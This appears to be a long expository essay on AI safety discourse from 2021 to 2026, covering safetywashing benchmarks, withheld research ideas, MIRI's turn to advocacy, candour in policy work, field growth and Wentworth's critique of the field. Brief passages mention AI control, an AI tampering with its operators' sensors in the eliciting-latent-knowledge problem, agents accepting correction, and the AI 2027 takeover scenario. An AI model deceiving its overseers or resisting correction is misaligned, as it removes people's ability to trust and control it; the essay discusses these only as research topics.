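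Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed in 2023 whether researchers should publish interpretability results at all, and found no general answer. They suggested that if work has a high potential to advance capabilities, researchers should first show it to a few trusted people, and that they should publish the rest widely. This is close to the limited sharing MIRI had considered, and it has the same weakness, since somebody must guess in advance how much the work could advance capabilities.

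*Safetywashing* (2024) instead measured the overlap, taking up Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal that researchers should report safety and general ability side by side. Ren and colleagues collected results from dozens of language models on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and on benchmarks that the field uses to measure safety. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the models' scores correlated with their general ability.

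Where safety scores rise with general ability, a bigger model gets a better safety score automatically, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had pointed out for anomaly detection. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing", and they found that it is possible with many benchmarks. One of them, commenting under Ngo's essay, said this was true of about half the benchmarks they tested, including those that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability, and that safety research concentrate on goals that can be advanced separately from general ability.

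This is the most systematic evidence in the dispute, but it addresses a narrower question than Ngo's. It shows that some scores can't distinguish safety research from ordinary progress, but not how much the research behind those scores sped up AI. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe, which would produce a correlation even if the safety work were separate and effective. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, and when their colleague described the results in 2026, another reader asked for data on current models.

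A strong correlation also doesn't make a safety property worthless. If bigger models do become more truthful, people are safer in that respect. But this kind of truthfulness will probably arrive without help from safety researchers, so they should look for safety properties that need their work.

### Ideas that people kept to themselves

Some people did hold back ideas they thought would speed up AI, without the support of an institution with a policy like MIRI's. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A model that gets 17 × 24 wrong when it answers immediately may get it right if it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68.

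According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about this technique more than a year before it became widely known, but chose not to publicise it for fear of speeding up progress in AI capabilities. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to the argument for WebGPT had also urged EleutherAI, a group that builds language models in the open, not to spread the idea. That researcher now doubts that the request made any difference and isn't sure about making one like it again.

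Others soon discovered chain-of-thought prompting, and it became standard. The readable reasoning that Marks counts among the good features of current AI systems descends from it. People had withheld as dangerous a technique that later became one of the main ways to monitor AI, a use its discoverers could easily have missed. They may still have been right to wait, but the example shows how poorly even careful people can sort helpful ideas from harmful ones.

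Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, made a similar decision in early 2023. At its first retreat, members discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on, as well as what people now call scaffolding or harnesses, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. They thought they understood why language models were bad at acting as agents and what to do about it. These ideas looked like an easy way to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory.

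Kulveit complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if his group had published, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026, when its funding improved. He doubts that most people can go on making such sacrifices. In his experience, people usually come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, rather than deciding to do harm for money. Intelligent people just find better justifications.

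Another commenter thought this account didn't convey the right mood. He said he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but he would rather not die, so trouble with funding seemed minor to him. Ngo hoped that a small group of people who rewarded restraint in one another could eventually become influential, as the early rationalists had.

Anthropic's restraint is more visible than Kulveit's but no easier to evaluate. The company had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei has said it didn't release it for fear of starting a race. Ngo credits Anthropic for this, although one of his readers wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake in the story. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the race started anyway. Another reader now wishes Anthropic had released its chatbot first, because it would then have won the many users who never try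 a second one.

Somebody suggested a way to credit researchers for keeping dangerous ideas secret. A researcher could write the idea down and post a cryptographic hash of the text, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the text but that only the same text will reproduce. Once others had published the idea, the researcher could release the text to prove they had it first. A reader who had considered doing this replied that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, and that few people will do that work for something they don't intend to use. Another reader doubted that having an idea deserved much credit, since most of the difficulty is in making it work.

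Kulveit agreed that it is hard to credit people for what they didn't do, since anyone can claim to have held something back. One reader proposed blaming people for the harm they cause instead, and hoped someone would quantify how much each decision to speed up the race had added to the risk of extinction.

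## Speaking openly about extinction, 2023–2026

ChatGPT's success made it easier to talk about extinction. Millions of people could now use a capable AI system, and some of those who had worried in private for years began to speak to newspapers and governments. The norm of candour therefore weakened only in parts of the field as it grew. Many people who worked on policy softened their language, while others spoke more bluntly, and to far larger audiences, than the early community ever had.

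### The TIME essay and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it understated the danger. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

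He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of chips that companies use to train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

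Yudkowsky later denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be ready to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He had been candid about the remedy as well as the danger because he thought every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and a writer who admits this helps opponents argue that the policy isn't worth the force it requires.

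Other people who worried about AI disagreed over whether the essay would help. Some discussed it under *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. One reader expected the essay to damage the field's credibility and alienate people who wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another had sent it to four friends outside the movement. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts took the possibility seriously, developers should slow down drastically. A second wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps.

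A third commenter thought the proposal made sense for somebody who put the chance of doom above 99 percent and was insane for anybody who put it below 20 percent. The dispute over the airstrikes was mainly about that probability, so different wording could not have resolved it.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that hundreds of experts and public figures had signed a single sentence. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed.

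Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The organisers wrote in a preamble, which was longer than the statement, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). A researcher who feared ridicule for voicing such concerns could now point to Hinton.

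Peter Norvig signed both the 2023 statement and the much milder open letter of 2015. A signature on the 2023 statement is stronger evidence of what the signer believed, because many computer scientists would have refused to sign a text that used the word "extinction".

But the signers didn't have to agree on much else. The statement contains no probability, date or explanation of how AI would kill people, and it doesn't specify who should do what. The head of an AI company could sign it and go on training the next model, whereas accepting Yudkowsky's essay would have meant closing the company.

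### MIRI turns to advocacy

MIRI had spent two decades trying to solve the technical problem, and in 2023 it largely stopped expecting anyone to solve it in time. MIRI (2024) said in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

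MIRI had become less hopeful about alignment research and more hopeful about the public. Its staff hadn't expected non-specialists to respond so sensibly to arguments about extinction. Yudkowsky's essay was TIME's most visited page for a week. When MIRI's new chief executive attended a forum on AI in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

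One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, objected in a note included in the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that the debate most lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from a consensus among researchers than from new laws in the next one to three years.

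A reader raised another risk. If MIRI told everybody that alignment was extremely hard, and the field then made progress, or seemed to, nobody would listen to its other warnings. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believed, and people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. This applies the early community's norm of argument to publicity, since it treats a public warning as a prediction that can fail.

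The communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published that May was blunter still. Its communications manager wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it". The Overton window is the range of positions people can take in public without seeming extreme. Several well-wishers had advised her to stay inside it and save up credibility. She answered that many other organisations were already doing this, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that no government would agree to something as drastic as a worldwide halt without hearing the full reason.

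In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, they argue that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with something like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They called for a global shutdown. The Singularity Institute had made much the same argument, but mainly in papers and on a web forum.

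### Softer words in policy work

The communications manager also wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public. She named no one, and MIRI had an interest in believing this, but Soares describes an example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

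Even people who had already been blunt sometimes used euphemisms. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon and hunts down the survivors with drones. One reader of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* complained on LessWrong that the *AI 2027* forecasters still used phrases such as "it could move against humans" in interviews and discussions.

Governments changed their vocabulary too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The evidence is mixed on whether this was another retreat from the subject of extinction. Yudkowsky had complained that "safety" had come to include unfair bank loans, and the new remit left such things out. But "security"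 suggests protection from criminals and hostile states, while the early community mainly feared a machine that its own well-meaning makers couldn't control. The institute went on studying that danger under its new name, so the change reflects what ministers wanted to talk about in public more than any change in its research.

### Is softened speech a lie?

Connor Leahy, who ran the startup Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour thought that much of this caution was dishonest. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they described reasoning they had heard from many people in AI safety. Somebody thinks that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but is infeasible, and expects that asking for it would make officials take them less seriously on smaller measures. They therefore talk only about the smaller measures, while taking care not to state anything false. Leahy and Alfour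 counted this as lying, because it predictably gives other people a false belief.

They also complained that this silence undermined everyone who spoke openly. When they said that AGI development should stop, people often replied that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Suppose that 60 of 100 safety researchers privately want a halt and only 10 admit it. An official who meets all 100 will reasonably conclude that a halt is a fringe position. The 50 who keep quiet each protect a little of their own influence, but their combined silence makes the other 10 look like extremists.

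Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or stop when its models reach specified levels of danger. Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between halting and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of "the loudest silence" on whether AGI development should stop.

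Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult. An unlikely witness supports him. A campaign group called Control AI had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20 percent and the overall chance of doom at 50 percent. The campaign could use those numbers because he had given them in public. (Control AI's director also worked at Conjecture, which its website didn't at first disclose. Commenters asked Leahy and Alfour to make any connection clear, so that people would know who was campaigning.)

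Some people who declined to call for a halt sincerely preferred another policy. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that some of them wanted to keep racing, but others had a different reason. One commenter put the chance of doom at about 35 percent but thought that good scaling policies, made compulsory by a regulator, could bring it below 5 percent, partly by forcing companies to stop when necessary. The commenter doubted that a pause in training alone would help much, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and create an overhang.

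Part of the charge is still valid. Another commenter observed that if ARC calls its own policy pragmatic, readers will infer that a halt is not pragmatic, which ARC had not argued. OliviaJ, who worked on AI policy, agreed in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. OliviaJ had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington, and thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words.

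Some critics insisted that an omission can't be a lie, an objection that *On lies and liars* records with some exasperation. Whether an omission counts as a lie matters less than what the listener ends up believing. Suppose an adviser visits a senator to discuss a bill on biological weapons, and he asks what worries her most. If extinction worries her most and she answers "bioweapons", she has misled him. If she tells him the truth and then returns to the bill, she has kept the norm of candour and can still do her job.

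### Does bluntness work?

People who soften their language usually say it gets them meetings and laws. The most disputed case is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the people drafting it to say much more explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to write a bill strong enough to address that threat. They didn't take his advice, the legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

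One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if they had watered it down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had never understood that anyone was talking about extinction, because they had attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. He also thought the bill looked suspicious, because nobody who believed that companies might kill everyone would ask them only for annual reports.

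Soares acknowledged that the veto fitted both theories. A commenter on his essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares had no firm answer. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight.

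That is a large concession to the drafters, at least for a single bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Its passage also supports the drafters' view that a modest bill can pass where a more ambitious one fails. It doesn't show whether such a law does much to prevent extinction, which was Soares's main point.

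His best evidence was the response to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Nearly all of these people took the subject seriously, and most gave a solid endorsement. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 admitted to being surprised.

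This shows that some eminent people will publicly endorse a very blunt warning, but not that the bluntness persuaded them, because Soares had no milder book to compare it with. He acknowledged that most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private. His friend noted that a strategy that worked in 2025 might still have failed in 2023. The commenter who had asked about the bill thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, both the blunt and the cautious were getting credit for a change they mostly hadn't caused.

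Soares's advice also fits some people's beliefs better than others'. He wanted people to set aside whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent and say confidently that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. One reader who leaned towards 25 percent answered that he couldn't honestly say this without knowing how the race would stop. He compared the demand to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime. They were right about the regime, but a good deal depended on what replaced it. Candour also requires people who think a badly designed halt would make things worse to say so.

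### What officials and company heads said next

By 2025 senior politicians were at least discussing AI's danger to humanity. On his podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" An interviewer asked Vance, by then vice-president, whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and enslave everybody else. Some of Soares's friends found both exchanges discouraging, since Cruz sounded dismissive and Vance seemed set on racing, but Soares was encouraged that the two men had engaged with the danger at all. The members of Congress who had privately praised his book were not yet willing to do so publicly.

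After company heads signed the 2023 statement together, they had less to lose by mentioning extinction, so critics began to examine how they talked about it afterwards. Early in 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. One critic close to MIRI complained that the essay opened with a caricature of Yudkowsky's and Soares's position, and that Amodei had argued earlier and louder than any other company head for racing against China. The critic also thought Anthropic's public messages made Anthropic sound like a normal company with a responsible attitude.

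The complaint is partisan, but it identifies a problem the 2023 statement couldn't settle. An executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still describe the people who want to stop as unreasonable. Readers then learn that the danger is real, but not that some well-informed people think the executive's company should close.

### The case that extinction crowds out the rest of the field

Some researchers object to the emphasis on extinction even when it is honest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes three drawbacks of treating AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent extinction. People who work on safety for other reasons may feel excluded. The public may come to think the field deals with nothing else. People who don't believe the predictions may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

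To find out what the field studies, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. The search covered papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a need for safe algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

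| Type of risk, from most to least common | Example of a well-cited contribution |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |
| Lack of monitoring | Checking methods that explain a network's decisions |
| System misspecification | Making a trained model forget data |
| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models on human feedback |
| Unsafe exploration | Testing whether a learning agent avoids dangerous actions |
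| Adversarial attacks | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model |
| Changing conditions | Training networks that still work on new kinds of data |
| Undesirable behaviour | Getting a rational agent to accept correction |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that makes aircraft and medicines safe, and that the field should welcome people with many different motives. Their review is good evidence that much of the research published as AI safety does not depend on the argument about extinction. Someone who had read only Yudkowsky would not know how many researchers work on noisy data.

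However, the method made this result likely. Searching for "robust" brings in a large statistical literature on outliers, and the review leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most papers that were not peer reviewed. People worried about extinction mostly published in those places, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The search also ended before most of the research that followed ChatGPT had been indexed.

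The least common category contains work on the early community's central questions, such as whether an agent would let people correct it and what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from the spread of topics that safety should be understood more broadly. The same spread would also appear if reviewers and hiring committees had steered researchers towards problems that had benchmarks. A count of papers can't show which explanation is right, or how much any of the problems matters.

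They also didn't test the three drawbacks. They would have had to ask researchers whether talk of extinction had put them off, or sceptics whether it had turned them against safety rules. The first drawback is easy to believe, since someone who wants reliable medical software may not like hearing that it isn't really safety. But MIRI can avoid that insult without toning down its warnings, as long as it doesn't claim that its own subject is the whole field.

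### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

A more common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords similarly called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

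In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 ordinary readers in three online experiments. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much the groups worried about each kind of harm.

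Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about bias and other present harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms to begin with, which suggests that twenty years of warnings from MIRI and its allies had not made catastrophe the public's main worry about AI.

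This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about what happens over months of news coverage, or what people do after the survey. Although a reader can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, a parliamentary committee that spends its afternoon on superintelligence has to hold its hearing on biased software another day, and a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as still unknown.

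*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses some of those institutional effects but offers no new data. Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and gives technology executives a prominent place in the debate. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction. Companies also worry a great deal about immediate harms, because those damage their brands. The criticism is most convincing where executives resist regulation and offer to police themselves, or where people speak only of distant, abstract systems and play down the harm from existing ones.

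## Growth of the field and standards of argument, 2021–2026

Public attention brought AI safety recruits as well as critics. In the early 2010s, people who posted arguments about AI on LessWrong could expect answers from readers who knew the same essays and remembered what they had posted the year before. By 2025 more than a thousand people worked on AI safety, and many had come to it through student clubs and training programmes. Some older members think the quality of argument fell as the field grew. Others think it rose, because the newcomers can run experiments, while the early community could only debate.

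### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post. It puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Three years earlier, the same person had counted 300 in technical research and 100 in the other group.

| Year | Full-time equivalents | Basis |
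|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 50 | Projected backwards from the size of organisations in 2025 |
| 2015 | At most 30 | The memory of somebody who was there |
| 2022 | About 400 | First count of organisations |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | Second count of organisations |

The compiler searched for organisations and used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety. For earlier years, the compiler assumed that every organisation had always had as many safety staff as it did in 2025. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, although Soares estimated that fewer than five people anywhere were working full time on alignment in mid-2014. The compiler accepted that the estimate for 2015 was too high. Because the early counts are inflated, the reported growth of 21 percent a year in technical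 staff is probably too low.

The current total may be too low as well. One reader noticed that the second count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number in 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The compiler attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and the new assumption about their size. People at the listed organisations found errors in both directions. A member of a Berkeley research centre credited with 10 researchers put the number nearer 18, while somebody at a Cambridge institute credited with 25 thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The total could therefore be wrong by several hundred, but after any plausible correction the field would still be too large for all its members to know one another, as they once did.

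The list also shows that little of the field still works on agent foundations, MIRI's old subject. By a sum of its entries, active organisations classed under agent foundations had 8 of the 604 technical staff, while interpretability had about 120 and organisations that test models for dangerous abilities had about 100. This split is rough because each organisation gets a single label, so all of Anthropic's safety researchers count as working on interpretability.

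Far more people want to join the field than it can take. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers for a few months. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Technical jobs only about doubled between 2022 and 2025. Competition should raise the quality of those admitted, but it also favours applicants with work that selectors can check quickly, such as code and finished papers, over those who have spent six months on a hard question and gained only a better sense of why it is hard.

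A commenter under Ngo's *What just happened?* doubted that the average MATS scholar even knows the main arguments for extinction risk well. Another described how this can lead junior researchers to copy a topic without learning the reasons for it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had developed "AI control", the study of how to get useful work from an AI without trusting it, for reasons that depended on its own skills and on the state of the field at the time. Many of the junior researchers who copied it rather wasted their time, in this commenter's view. Short grants and training programmes had them writing code by their third day, when they might have done better to read for six weeks and then propose experiments that AI companies could run.

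That commenter blamed mentors and funders as much as the juniors, who may have feared that a request for six weeks of reading would be poorly received. These are two people's impressions, and nobody seems to have tested what MATS scholars know. But the second account describes a specific way growth could weaken argument. The early community had time to argue about whether a project was worth doing because few people were waiting for results.

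### LessWrong and the Lightcone offices

In April 2023, LessWrong's moderators announced that they would expect more of new users, because many had come to talk about AI without knowing the forum's standards or its earlier discussions. They turned away more first contributions and limited how often some people could post.

This was a direct attempt to preserve the norm of argument. A forum that lets everybody reopen every question will struggle to get past the basics. But a newcomer who hasn't read the Sequences and a sceptic who has read them and found them unconvincing may write similar comments, so moderators who treat some questions as settled will sometimes turn away the sceptic.

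Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. Between 500 and 600 people used them at some point, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023, and Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published their internal messages about the decision as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

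Habryka had supported the offices on the assumption that the people in and around them were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX deepened his doubts. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised large sums to effective altruist causes and turned out to have defrauded his customers. Habryka thought FTX was an extreme case but not very different in kind from the rest of the movement, which he considered too willing to mislead people for the sake of a good outcome. He could no longer justify helping everything around him grow.

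Several of Habryka's complaints were about argument. He thought a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit", so they judged research by the impression it would make. He also thought people increasingly had to know the latest machine learning before they felt entitled to contribute. He admitted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, which he said was probably a terrible mistake.

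Habryka's most specific evidence was that several influential people had privately asked him to delete posts and comments, or to threaten their writers with moderation. The subjects included OpenAI's apparent lack of seriousness about alignment and the use of gene drives (a way to spread a gene through a wild population) against malaria. None of the people who asked had first posted a reply arguing against what they wanted removed. Habryka thought users would have comfortably discussed most of these ideas seven years earlier.

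A community weakens its norm of argument when it prefers private requests for deletion to public replies, even if it gains in other ways. Habryka is the only source for this, and he doesn't say how many requests there were. He also wrote that people whose surroundings become more professional often miss the old ways and invent sophisticated reasons why they were better, which is a reason to discount his own pessimism.

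Pace's reasons overlapped with Habryka's. He saw more people who wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues, and fewer who had come because they cared about getting the answer right. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about a piece of research or trying to learn how the rewards worked, because both asked the same questions. Another visitor was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, it turned out that the visitor didn't know much about him and had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

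Pace blamed his own admissions policy for part of this. He had let in people who were in good standing with the main funders and organisations, and their standing had come to matter more than whether he respected their work. He thought fewer than a dozen people had ever done really great alignment research, yet anyone who showed some intelligence soon became a "great researcher" for newcomers to learn from.

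Lightcone still brings people together at its later venue, Lighthaven, which mostly hosts conferences and charges for them. Habryka's team says charging makes relationships less sycophantic, since a paying guest doesn't depend on the host's good opinion. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with more than 100 who had regular access to the old offices.

### Wentworth's streetlight

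Habryka and Pace worried mainly about people's motives. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that a field can go wrong even when everybody in it is sincere. The essay begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers similarly work on problems that are easy rather than on those that might decide whether humanity survives.

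His first explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob both finish a computer science degree and get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone, possibly the AI itself, has tampered with the sensors its operators rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into policy. Bob works on debate between AIs and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

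As an invented example of how strong the effect can be, suppose 100 people start on the hard problem and 100 on the easy one, and each year 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second leave. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one. The easy problem then has 92 percent of the researchers, although nobody has lied or changed their mind about which problem matters more. As Wentworth says, the same thing would happen if the easy problem were the right one to work on, so a lopsided field doesn't by itself prove that anything has gone wrong.

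Wentworth argues that selection also operates inside companies. In his example, Sam, a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI, needs a safety strategy and consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul (names Wentworth says he chose "for no particular reason"). Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Paul's views, on a loose reading, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than Paul was.

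His second explanation is that people flinch from the hard problems. Carol is also studying how to get an AI to report what it knows, and she realises that if the sensors can't be trusted, she can't learn by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate feedback, but she can't see where to begin, so within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she may excuse this by saying that she has added a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it at all, because her friends treat the work as valuable.

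Arguing Carol out of one excuse won't help, because she will find another. Wentworth therefore proposes recruiting people who can see a way forward and so don't flinch. In his experience, these are most often physicists. He blames university effective altruism clubs, which he considers the main source of recruits, for attracting fairly ordinary science students. He thinks the central problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate (he has only an undergraduate degree himself, but studied widely). He also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, as some had begun to do at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment.

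### What other researchers answered

Wentworth linked to essays arguing that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, rather than trying to prove it himself, and asked critics to respond there. A complete case would have run to hundreds of pages. He also apologised for treating the researchers he was describing like children told to be quiet while the grown-ups talked. But explaining why people are mistaken convinces only readers who already agree that they are. Other readers have nothing to answer except a description of their own minds. The early community warned against arguing this way in its writings on how to argue.

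One LessWrong reviewer called the essay "armchair psychologizing" and said it was his least favourite kind of post on the site. Another said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. That reviewer also cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is predictably poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If the same is true of alignment, Wentworth's description may be accurate without being a sign of unusual decay. A third reviewer, who had come to admire the essay, thought Wentworth was wrong to treat alignment as one big problem that everybody must tackle directly, since a researcher with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

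A sharper objection came from a commenter with friends at Redwood, Christiano's Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The commenter said these people care about the large problem, claim to be working on it, and would want to know if their projects were useless. If Wentworth is right, he ought to be able to convince them, and the commenter was fairly sure he couldn't. Wentworth replied that such people usually accept that their method won't solve alignment, but they won't give up the belief that their work is valuable, so they say it may be a useful part of some larger solution. He thinks this is harder than it sounds, because it's difficult to design a useful part for a machine when nobody knows what the machine is.

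This exchange shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. Wentworth's theory and the theory that he is wrong both predict that able people who know his arguments will still disagree with him. To distinguish the two, Wentworth could name in advance a result that one of these groups would fail to achieve, or the groups could name a result that would make them stop.

One of Wentworth's allies conceded that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from the easy ones, as much of early science did, but he expected this to take far longer than humanity has. On this view, the disagreement is largely about how much time is left, and a researcher who thinks powerful AI is 40 years away can reasonably start with the easy problems.

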